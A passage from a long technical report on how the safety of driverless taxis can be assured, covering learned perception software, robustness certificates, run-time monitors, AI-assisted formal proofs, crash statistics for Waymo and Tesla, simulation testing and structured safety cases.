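The formula only works if the vehicle has detected the car in front. Driverless taxis usually do this with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training on labelled examples. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so there is no complete specification to prove the network against. In *TIGARS*, the report of a British and Japanese project on assuring autonomous vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) accept that some vision software may be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for safety, but they are more hopeful about learned planning software.

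AMLAS, a method from the University of York, instead builds a case from the way a team specifies, trains and tests a learned component. The example taxi shows how it works. Setting vf to zero in the RSS formula gives the distance the taxi needs to stop for a stationary person, which is 39.8 metres at 15 m/s. Its perception software must therefore detect pedestrians at least 40 metres away. AMLAS has six stages:

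1. In scoping, the team defines the component's job and takes its safety requirement from the wider system. Here the requirement is to detect pedestrians by 40 metres.
2. The team turns this into measurable targets for the network. It might allow one missed pedestrian in 10,000, and require the same performance at dusk and in rain.
3. Data management covers what data the team needs, how it collects them and how it checks them.
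4. In model learning, the team trains the network and records why it chose that design.
5. In model verification, the team tests the network on data kept apart from the data used in training.
6. In deployment, the team installs the network and checks that it still meets its requirements with the real cameras, computers and surrounding software.

Each stage produces evidence and part of an argument for the safety case. A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one, for example to collect more pictures taken at dusk.

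AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant data resemble what the taxis will meet, so pictures from a city with different road markings are less relevant. Completeness is hard to achieve because five kinds of pedestrian, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five distances make 300 combinations, and a collection of a million pictures could still contain no wheelchair user in the rain at night. Accuracy matters for the test pictures as well as the training pictures. If labellers overlook one pedestrian in a hundred, the test cannot show that the network misses only one in 10,000. Balance matters because a network can do well overall on pictures taken mostly in daylight and still be poor at night.

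Even a system built on excellent data can face distribution shift, which occurs when the inputs it receives in use differ from those in its training and test data, for example because of a new camera model, growing use of electric unicycles or a low winter sun. A test score applies only to conditions like those in the test. When conditions change, the network may give no warning and can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The team can reduce the problem by testing on data from other places and seasons, and by training a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, though that detector also needs testing.

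Training data pass through a long chain of libraries and tools, often written in Python, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a fault in that chain can reduce the accuracy of the finished network. They found that static analysis, which examines code without running it, can build confidence in this supporting software. Where no suitable tool for Python exists, they suggest that organisations consider rewriting safety-critical software in a language that engineers can verify.

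### What a certified robustness bound promises

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a system fail. A change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a photograph, and a few stickers on a road sign can make it misclassify the sign. Developers test for this by attacking their own networks. If no attack succeeds, the network may be robust, or the developers may have missed an attack that works.

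A certified robustness bound is a proof that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, will alter the network's answer. For example, a detector much simpler than a real one might multiply the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, by a weight, add up the results, and report a pedestrian if the total is above zero. If a picture scores 1.2 and the absolute values of the weights add up to 100, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.01 can lower the score by at most 100 × 0.01 = 1. The score stays at 0.2 or more, so the detector will still report a pedestrian. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.02, the score could fall to −0.8, and the guarantee no longer holds.

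A real network has many layers, so a verifier calculates the range of values that each layer could produce and passes that range on to the next. The ranges tend to become wider than they need to be, so the verifier may fail to certify a picture that no attacker could exploit. A missing certificate therefore does not prove that an attack exists.

More exact methods are hard to scale. Many networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. If the permitted changes to a picture could make a unit's input either negative or positive, an exact verifier has to consider both cases. With fifty such units, there can be up to about a million billion combinations. Good tools rule out most of them without examining each one, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. There is therefore no fixed limit on the size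 of network that engineers can verify. A tool might succeed with a large network when only a few pixels can change and fail with a much smaller one when every pixel can.

Certificates have a more basic limitation that faster computers would not remove. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that "pointwise robustness", meaning robustness around individual inputs, gives no evidence that the whole system is robust. The certificate in the example covers only one picture and faint changes to it. It does not cover the next picture, the same pedestrian turning sideways or stepping half behind a van, or a sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal. If the network misses the pedestrian in the original picture, a certificate would only prove that it also misses them when the brightness changes slightly.

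Developers often report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which it has a certificate. A certified accuracy of 70% at a limit of 0.01 is a useful measure of resistance to faint tampering and can show that one network is more robust than another. It does not mean that the taxi will detect 70% of pedestrians under attack, because the attacker may exceed the limit and the street may differ from the test pictures.

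### Run-time monitors

Another approach, called run-time assurance, limits the damage that a complex controller can do when nobody can verify it completely. The controller drives most of the time, but a run-time monitor switches control to a backup when the system reaches a set limit. The backup does something simple enough to verify, such as braking to a stop in the same lane. If the monitor always switches in time and the backup always works from that point, the safety argument no longer depends on the complex controller. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend considering this design because it reduces the trust needed in learned components.

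The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed, which is well before a crash looks likely. With the RSS rule, it would switch to the backup when the gap falls to d. Any delay in switching counts as part of the response time. If the monitor and backup add 0.2 seconds to the original half-second response time, d rises from 25.7 to 30.5 metres.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in safety-argument templates written for Dstl, divide the run-time monitor into three guards, which check the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On an autonomous taxi, the first might detect fog outside the operational design domain, the second a failed camera and the third a dangerous steering command.

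Strauss and Mitsch use a monitor to check whether their proof still applies. It checks whether the model allows the change from one set of measurements to the next. If the front car slows faster than the model's limit, bmax, the monitor reports that the model no longer matches what is happening. By then, the rear car may already be too close. The monitor could also miss a sensor that consistently overstates the gap, because each reading might follow plausibly from the last.

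#### When the monitor has the same blind spot

Suppose the controller and the monitor both use a list of nearby objects from the same neural network. The network misses a person in dark clothing 30 metres ahead, and the next object on the list is a car 80 metres away. The controller keeps driving, and the monitor calculates that the gap is ample. The backup could have braked and reduced the force of the collision, but the monitor never triggers it.

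A monitor with its own sensors can avoid this. Radar or a laser scanner, for example, can detect a solid object in the road without having to recognise it as a person. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed using at least two independent sensing subsystems to detect any object. They estimated that this would reduce the driving data needed for validation to around 100,000 hours, compared with a billion hours for a purely statistical demonstration of their target fatality rate.

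The saving depends heavily on the monitor failing independently of the main system. If the main system misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and the monitor independently misses one in 10,000, both will miss about one in 100 million. But if the same conditions, such as heavy rain, often cause both to fail, the monitor might miss one in every hundred pedestrians that the main system misses. Both would then miss one in a million, a hundred times as many, even though the monitor's overall miss rate could be the same. Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers not to assume independence, and to look for correlated failures in experimental data where they can. Testing the monitor on pedestrians that the main system has already missed is a more efficient way to find these failures than ordinary driving.

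A more sensitive monitor also produces more false alarms. If the example fleet covers 10 million miles a year and brakes unnecessarily once every 10,000 miles, it will make 1,000 needless stops a year, or almost three a day. Some could cause rear-end collisions. Even when the alarm is real, stopping can be the wrong response, for instance on a railway crossing. The developer therefore has to verify the choice of safe response as well as the brakes that carry it out.

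### Cheaper proofs and the choice of specification

Cost was the main objection to formal verification for decades, and it is now a much weaker one. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how its AI model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Anthropic did the work with its partner Theorem.

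The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a claim that the program would exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The claims covered 239 entry points. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, an established proof-checking program, checked them. The work took a few weeks.

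By comparison, according to Anthropic, verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years. But engineers proved that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of code do exactly what their specification requires, which is a much stronger result than showing that a program does not crash. The proofs for the 123 libraries also concern single-threaded programs on a model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. They do not rule out other bugs, so a library could pass and still return the wrong answer every time.

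*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at Google DeepMind that proved stronger properties, namely secrecy and authentication, for the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read because a small program checks them. But the proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves, and the program does not check whether these are correct. A human guides the agent that writes the specifications.

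Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI is well suited to writing proofs because the checker will reject any invalid proof a model invents. He is right about invalid proofs, but the checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that a formal model may not match the code it is meant to describe. They work for a formal verification company, so they have an interest in presenting the job as difficult, but their examples are persuasive. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of the consensus software inside Etcd, a widely used database, it essentially reproduced the textbook version from the original academic paper. The description passed every check but bore little relation to Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored near 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for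 agreement with the real code.

The specification may also fail to express what people wanted. In another of their examples, an AI system had to formalise a false arithmetic statement that assumed 3^x = 5. The system made x a natural number, and the false conclusion became provable because no natural number satisfies the equation. An engineer could make the same mistake with a taxi by proving that it never hits anything when the gap is both more than 40 metres and less than 30. The proof would be valid but would not apply to any situation that can occur.

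Human review catches fewer bad specifications than one might hope. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark for testing whether AI can write programs and prove them correct. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, although its creators had accepted every one. These entries covered small programming problems, and a specification for driving through a city would be far harder to get right. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) had already identified the lack of clear requirements as a significant bottleneck for verifying autonomous systems. This bottleneck matters more as proofs become easier to produce, because a company can now prove many properties without first deciding whether they are the right ones.

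An authority that receives such a proof should therefore focus mostly on the specification and the assumptions. It can test the specification on cases with known answers, including recordings of real crashes, to check that the specification rejects bad driving and accepts good driving. It can also ask where each number came from. If the company assumes that its taxis can brake at 4 m/s², someone has to measure their braking on a wet road with worn tyres.

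## Measuring safety with simulation, test scenarios and road miles

A proof that a taxi's software keeps the required gap can't show how often the cameras miss a pedestrian or how often the car in front brakes harder than the rule allows for. Developers have to measure those things by counting what happens on the road or by staging dangerous situations in simulation and on test tracks. Road miles are the more convincing evidence because nobody has to argue that they resemble real driving. But it takes an enormous number of them to show anything about the worst harms.

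### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose the example fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash, and the company wants to claim that its fatal-crash rate is below λ per mile. If fatal crashes occur independently and at a constant rate, a fleet whose true rate is λ will have none in n miles with probability e^(−λn). A more dangerous fleet would be even less likely to have a clean record. The company can make its claim with confidence C once that probability has fallen to 1 − C, so the distance it needs is:

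n = −ln(1 − C)/λ

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. The human benchmark in the example is one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so the company needs 300 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take its fleet 30 years. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same method to the actual American rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

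Even if the taxis had half the fatal crash rate of human drivers, they would probably fail this test. They would average 1.5 fatal crashes in 300 million miles, and the chance of having none would be only 22%. A single fatal crash raises the required distance to about 474 million miles.

Aviation engineers had met the same difficulty with much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli of NASA (1993) considered flight software that may fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. The formula requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years on one machine. They concluded that testing could not establish such rates. Running several versions side by side didn't solve the problem either, because nobody could show that the versions would fail independently.

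Littlewood and Strigini concluded, also in 1993, that if all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for some period without failing, its chance of getting through another period of the same length is only about even. Thirty years without a failure would therefore give the taxis roughly a 50% chance of thirty more.

More common harms provide enough evidence much sooner. Human drivers would average ten injury crashes in 10 million miles. If the taxis drive that far in their first year and have only four, the company could claim with 95% confidence that they have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers, after one year instead of thirty. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, a fleet no better than human drivers would have a probability of about 0.03 of four or fewer crashes. Five crashes would be too many to support the claim, because the probability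 of five or fewer is about 0.07.

Smaller improvements take longer to show. A fleet that has eight injury crashes a year where human drivers would have ten would need about seven years at that rate to show this 20% improvement with the same confidence. These calculations all assume a constant crash rate, but the rate may change when the fleet moves to a new city or the company updates its software.

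### What earlier evidence can add

The formula uses no evidence from before the taxis' first mile, although in practice the company has proofs, track results and the record of earlier versions. Bayesian inference can combine this prior evidence with the road record, but in its usual form the assessor has to assign a probability to every possible crash rate. Hardly anyone could justify such detailed probabilities, and an assessor can easily choose convenient ones without noticing.

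Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London developed, asks the assessor for much less. In a simple version, the assessor gives one probability, θ, that the crash rate is at or below a demanding engineering target, ε. The calculation then assumes the least favourable case that fits this opinion. If the system meets the target, it only just meets it. If it doesn't, its rate is just above the claimed limit λ, where a bad system is hardest to distinguish from a good one. After n miles without a fatal crash, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than λ should be at least:

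θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−λn)]

Suppose the target is one fatal crash per billion miles, a tenth of the human rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the taxis meet this target needs 83 million miles without a fatal crash to become 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The requirement rises to 173 million miles for an assessor who starts at 80%, and to 327 million for one who starts at 50%, slightly more than the original formula required. An assessor who is already 95% confident that the taxis meet the target needs no road miles at all, so the source of that initial confidence matters a great deal.

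The company can legitimately base its prior on several kinds of evidence. A proof that the taxi never starts a turn while its data show someone on the crossing rules out one way of crashing. Track tests provide evidence about the brakes, and so does the crash record of a closely related earlier version about the new one, with some discount for what has changed. But the company can't use the same miles both to support the prior and as new evidence. It also shouldn't count a certificate that only confirms its paperwork is in order.

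A harder problem is that little of this evidence can show whether the target was met. The company might have released twenty earlier versions and been pleased with all of them, but nobody would know how many met a limit of one fatal crash per billion miles, because none drove anywhere near that far. A figure of 90% would still be largely a judgement, but it would be a single judgement that an outsider could find and challenge.

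### Scenarios, test tracks and simulation

Most road miles are uneventful, so a company can learn more per test by concentrating on situations in which its taxis might crash. Regulators expect it to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs approval of fully automated vehicles, relies heavily on traffic scenarios, which it divides into nominal scenarios (ordinary interactions with traffic), critical scenarios (such as heavy rain or low sun that dazzles a camera) and failure scenarios (in which part of the vehicle stops working).

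A scenario catalogue is a structured list of such situations. One entry might be "a car in the next lane cuts in", with a range of values for quantities such as the two cars' speeds, the gap between them, the sideways speed, the braking that follows and the road's grip. Each combination of values is one test. Six quantities with ten values each give a million tests for this entry alone, so engineers run nearly all of them in simulation and concentrate on the combinations closest to a crash.

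To turn the results into a crash rate, engineers need to know how often each situation occurs. Suppose the fleet meets a severe cut-in once every 10,000 miles, or 1,000 times a year, and the simulated taxi crashes in 20 of 100,000 severe cut-ins. That is one crash in 5,000, so the company should expect about 0.2 crashes a year from this cause. If severe cut-ins are really five times as common, it should expect about one crash a year, even if every simulation was correct, so engineers need to check the frequencies as carefully as they check the simulator.

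On a test track, engineers use real vehicles, with robots driving the other cars and dummies in place of pedestrians. The tyres, brakes and sensors behave as they do on the road, but each run takes time, so engineers can do relatively few. If a self-driving taxi stops for the dummy in all 100 runs, its true failure rate could still be almost 3%, at 95% confidence. Track tests can therefore expose a serious fault but can't show that a fault is rare. They are also the main way to check the simulator's accuracy.

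#### How a simulator earns belief

The European Commission's rules call for criteria to assess validation results from "virtual toolchains", the linked programs that simulate the vehicle and its surroundings. A simulator is credible only for a particular use. A simulator that predicts braking well on dry roads may be useless for judging whether a camera can detect a cyclist at dusk.

For the example taxi, engineers could start by checking the simulator against individual parts, such as the brakes. In the simulator, braking from 15 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 28.1 metres. If the real taxi takes 29 metres on a dry track, the error is about 3%, and the team can allow for it. If the taxi manages only 3 m/s² on a wet track, it takes 37.5 metres, and a simulator that still predicts 28.1 metres is more than nine metres short. The team then has to correct the model or stop using it for rain.

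The team then tests the parts together by replaying track tests and recorded road events in the simulator. It compares when the simulated and real taxis detected the hazard, when they braked and how close they came to it. The team should set the acceptable error before looking at the results, and keep some events back so that nobody can adjust the model to fit them. It should also vary uncertain inputs, such as the assumed reaction time of other drivers. If the simulated taxi passes the test comfortably but crashes after a small change to one of these inputs, the pass is weak evidence of safety.

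Perception is harder to simulate than motion. Many simulations skip the cameras and give the planning software a correct list of nearby objects. This can test planning well, but the simulated vehicle will never miss a pedestrian. Developers can instead generate artificial camera images, but then they have to show that the perception network makes the same mistakes on these as on real images. Matching the average error rate isn't enough if the network misses people in dark clothing on real streets but people beside shop windows in the simulator.

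#### What the tests can miss

A catalogue of test scenarios contains only situations that somebody thought of or recorded. Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put their own system in the place of each driver. According to Waymo, the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is impressive evidence about fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but not about crashes that only a machine would cause, because human crash records don't contain any.

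A team can roughly estimate how much a catalogue leaves out by using a method from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose the fleet has logged 100,000 unusual events, and 50 of them are each the only recorded example of their type. The chance that the next event is of a new type is then about 50 in 100,000, or one in 2,000. This estimate depends on how finely the team divides events into types, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new types will be, but a company can still use it to recognise when it is too early to stop looking.

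Engineers can also tune a system to its test. If they run the same 1,000 scenarios every night and fix each failure, the taxis will eventually pass all 1,000. The taxis may then drive better in general, or they may only handle the particular speeds and gaps on the list. An authority can check by changing those values or by testing on scenarios it has kept secret. If the pass rate then drops from 100% to 96%, the lower figure is more credible. The secret set also becomes less useful over time, because the company learns something about its contents from each failure the authority reports.

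### What the crash records of driverless fleets show

Waymo now has enough driverless miles for a direct comparison with human drivers. Its own regularly updated figures cover 271.3 million of these miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The approximate counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

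| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. The benchmark comes from police reports and official mileage for the same areas, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the injury figure for human drivers, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 700 injury crashes and the reduction about 74%. The uncertainty about unreported crashes is larger than the statistical interval but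 much too small to reverse the result.

A fair comparison must also use the same unit for both crash rates. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Comparing crashes per mile for all traffic with crashed vehicles per mile for one fleet therefore makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and the traffic it is compared with.

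The method was peer reviewed in an earlier paper by Waymo researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and the company lets anyone download the underlying data. But Waymo chose the outcomes and the benchmark, which is the average crash rate of all human drivers, including those who are drunk or distracted. Waymo explains that it can't calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also can't adjust the comparison for the time of day, and it combines results from several software versions.

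#### Independent studies

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They started with the crash reports that operators must file under a standing order from NHTSA. Until 2025 the order covered very minor contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers seldom report such contacts, so a raw comparison would be biased against autonomous vehicles.

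Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 (22%). Waymo vehicles with no driver were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

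The results vary more by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin. The Austin result means very little because the sample is so small. Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had two crashes there in about 555,000 miles, and that human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance.

The two sources differ widely on how often human drivers crash in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo's figure includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its taxis work, while Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area. Either choice is defensible, but the size of the improvement over human drivers, though probably not its existence, depends on which streets are compared.

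Waymo also has a stake in most of the remaining evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo on insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Property-damage claims were 88% lower and bodily-injury claims 92% lower than for the general driving population. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment. Claims data don't depend on what people report to the police, and the second comparison answers the objection that Waymo's cars do better only because they are newer.

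Even the IIHS study used mileage that Waymo supplied and crash descriptions that the operators wrote, and those descriptions may be slanted. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model classify crashes from the operators' accounts. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other party, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Using the points of contact instead, Jang found that automated vehicles in the more serious rear-end crashes were still far more often the vehicle in front. They hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while the ratio for human drivers was one to one.

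#### Empty cars, tow trucks and missing mileage

A driverless taxi is empty on its way to a customer, so a crash then can injure only people outside it. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles were empty. Jang found that 66% of human crashes in the comparison involved an injury, against 28% of driverless ones. Among driverless cars with someone on board, the figure was 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, unless the taxis add a lot of traffic, but it doesn't show that the taxis drive better than humans.

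Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed are down 82%, the same as injury crashes. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage in crashes per mile, though they matter a lot when comparing crash severity.

Towing is another misleading measure of severity. Operators tow any automated vehicle that can no longer drive itself, and a broken sensor may be enough to cause this. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. When Jang treated every tow as a sign of a serious crash, driverless vehicles seemed to have ten times the expected share of backing crashes. The excess disappeared when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

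Jang's study compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it covers every operator that files reports. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers. The mix can't show how often an operator crashes. That requires mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that Waymo is the only company that publishes enough of it. The favourable figures therefore cover one company, which volunteered them. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample that a human driver might have reported, but outsiders can't tell whether that number is high or low for the distance it drove.

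#### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. In their data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce an average of 1.1 fatal crashes, and none about a third of the time, so Waymo's record is weak evidence that its cars have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers.

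The larger record, 271.3 million miles, is closer to being informative. At the same human rate, there would be about six fatal crashes in that distance, and a fleet would need to have no more than one to be significantly better at 95% confidence. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small to give a significant result, but its figure of about three crashes with serious injury or worse includes fatal ones. Even if all three had been fatal, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about one time in seven.

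The fall in serious injuries does not establish that deaths have fallen roughly in line. The two tend to go together for human drivers, and Waymo's taxis don't speed or drink, but the ratio of deaths to injuries may be different for a machine. A rare fault that leaves the taxi at full speed could raise that ratio while hardly changing the injury figures. More miles would show whether deaths have fallen as much as injuries, and Waymo is accumulating them quickly.

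### The dispute over Tesla's figures

Tesla's statistics for "Full Self-Driving" cover a driver-assistance system, which requires a person to watch the road and be ready to take over. The crash record therefore reflects both the software and the person supervising it, so even accurate statistics would not show how the software would perform alone.

*Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, states that Elon Musk and other Tesla leaders had increasingly cited statistics they said proved Full Self-Driving up to ten times safer than human drivers. Researchers told Reuters that the comparison is inaccurate because Tesla sets its own crashes in which an airbag deployed against a national rate that includes much milder ones. If human drivers had four recorded crashes per million miles, and an airbag deployed in one of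 them, this method would make a system with the same crash record look four times safer than human drivers.

The cars in the comparison group are also older. The average American car has fewer safety features than the average Tesla, so some of the difference would remain even if every Tesla owner switched the system off. The claims study of Waymo's taxis dealt with this by adding a benchmark of recent models.

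In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal called the analysis "weak and misleading" and asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the underlying crash data. Reuters reported that Tesla had also presented the figures to European regulators when seeking approval. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. None of this shows that the system is dangerous. Its true crash rate could be lower than the human average, but the published comparison can't establish that it is, let alone by a factor of ten.

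### Why California stopped counting disengagements

For years, the best-known statistic about self-driving cars was the number of miles between disengagements. A disengagement happens when the automated system switches off or the test driver takes over. California required companies to report disengagements, and people used the reports to rank them, assuming that a better system needs less help.

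Comparing companies by miles per disengagement fails when they test differently. One company might drive 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads with ten disengagements, while another drives the same distance downtown with 100 because it tells its test drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt. The first has 10,000 miles per disengagement and the second only 1,000, but the second may have the better software and almost certainly has the more careful test programme. A company could also improve its score by telling drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would make testing more dangerous. The statistic also has no obvious meaning for cars with no driver to take over, the kind regulators most need to judge.

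In rules finalised in 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles stopped requiring reports of every deactivation of the automated system. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included routine and precautionary deactivations and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Test drivers' interventions now have to be reported only if they respond to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The department also defines immobilisations, in which a driverless vehicle gets stuck and needs someone to move it, and requires more operational data every month or quarter.

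Companies had asked for the narrower measure, partly to avoid the work of reporting harmless events. It is more relevant to safety than the old one, but its usefulness depends heavily on what companies count as a malfunction. If every component works as designed and the network still fails to recognise a pedestrian, a company might record the driver's intervention as a precaution. The department can ask for details of particular incidents on public roads, and may need to do so quite often to find out how each company defines a malfunction.

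## Writing the safety case and having it independently challenged

The company that runs the example fleet now has a proof about its turning rule, test scores for its perception software, simulation results and some road miles. None of these shows on its own that the taxis are acceptably safe. The company has to combine them into one argument, its safety case, which some laws make a condition of approval. The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe, so its value depends heavily on who checks it and what they can see.

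### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the taxis detect pedestrians at night". Evidence is a concrete fact, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and it is easy to leave out. Someone who reads only that 30,000 tests succeeded can't tell why those tests are enough, or whether any took place in the rain.

Arguments are also hard to follow in long documents. The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, *LLMs as Judges*, 2025). Many teams therefore draw the argument as a diagram, most often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle is a goal, GSN's term for a claim. A parallelogram is a strategy for breaking a claim into smaller ones, and a circle is a solution, which refers to evidence. Other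 shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning that nobody has supported it yet.

The table sets out a small part of a safety case for the taxis.

| Label | Element | Wording | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | Taxis running version 4 are acceptably safe on the city's mapped streets, at up to 40 mph, in any weather except fog | Top claim |
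| C1 | Context | "Acceptably safe" means fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same conditions, with no increase for pedestrians | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue separately about each hazard in the hazard log | G1 |
| G2 | Goal, undeveloped | The risk of hitting another vehicle is acceptably low | S1 |
| G3 | Goal | The risk of hitting a pedestrian at night is acceptably low | S1 |
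| G4 | Goal, undeveloped | The risk from stopping in a dangerous place is acceptably low | S1 |
| G5 | Goal | At night the taxis detect pedestrians at least 40 metres away and miss fewer than one in 10,000 | G3 |
| Sn1 | Solution | 30,000 night-time encounters kept out of the training data, with no misses | G5 |
| A1 | Assumption | These encounters resemble the ones the taxis will have in the city | G5 |
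| G6 | Goal | A taxi that detects a pedestrian 40 metres away stops in time | G3 |
| Sn2 | Solution | Proof of the braking rule and braking tests on a dry track | G6 |
| A2 | Assumption | The brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² on any road the taxis use | G6 |

The figure of 30,000 encounters comes from the same formula as the road miles. With no misses in that many, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 10,000. The 40 metres comes from the stopping distance at 15 m/s, or about 34 mph.

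The argument is undeveloped for two of the three hazards, so nobody should accept G1 yet. A reader can find that gap much faster in the table than in 500 pages of prose. The assumptions deserve as much attention as the evidence, because if A2 is wrong, G6 can be false even if every test result is genuine. Once the taxis are in service, the company can monitor its assumptions with safety performance indicators, which are measurements that give warning when an assumption stops holding.

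### SACE and UL 4600

A team can draw a tidy diagram and still leave out the hazards that autonomy brings. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, sets out a method meant to prevent this. The method assumes an ordinary safety engineering process and adds what an autonomous system needs. It divides the top claim, that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, into safety inside the defined operating context and safety outside it. The fragment for the taxis covers only safety inside that context, since it contains nothing about what a taxi does when fog sets in halfway through a journey.

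SACE has eight stages:

1. The team defines the operating context: what the system does for itself, the conditions it works in and the scenarios it will meet. The level of detail matters. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too coarse a category, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety.
2. It identifies hazardous scenarios by combining a situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision. One might be that a taxi is turning at an unlit junction, someone is on the crossing and the taxi decides to go.
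3. It writes a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to deal with those scenarios. This could include a lower speed at night beside parked cars.
4. It turns the concept into safety requirements for each level of the design, and checks that nothing has been lost on the way down.
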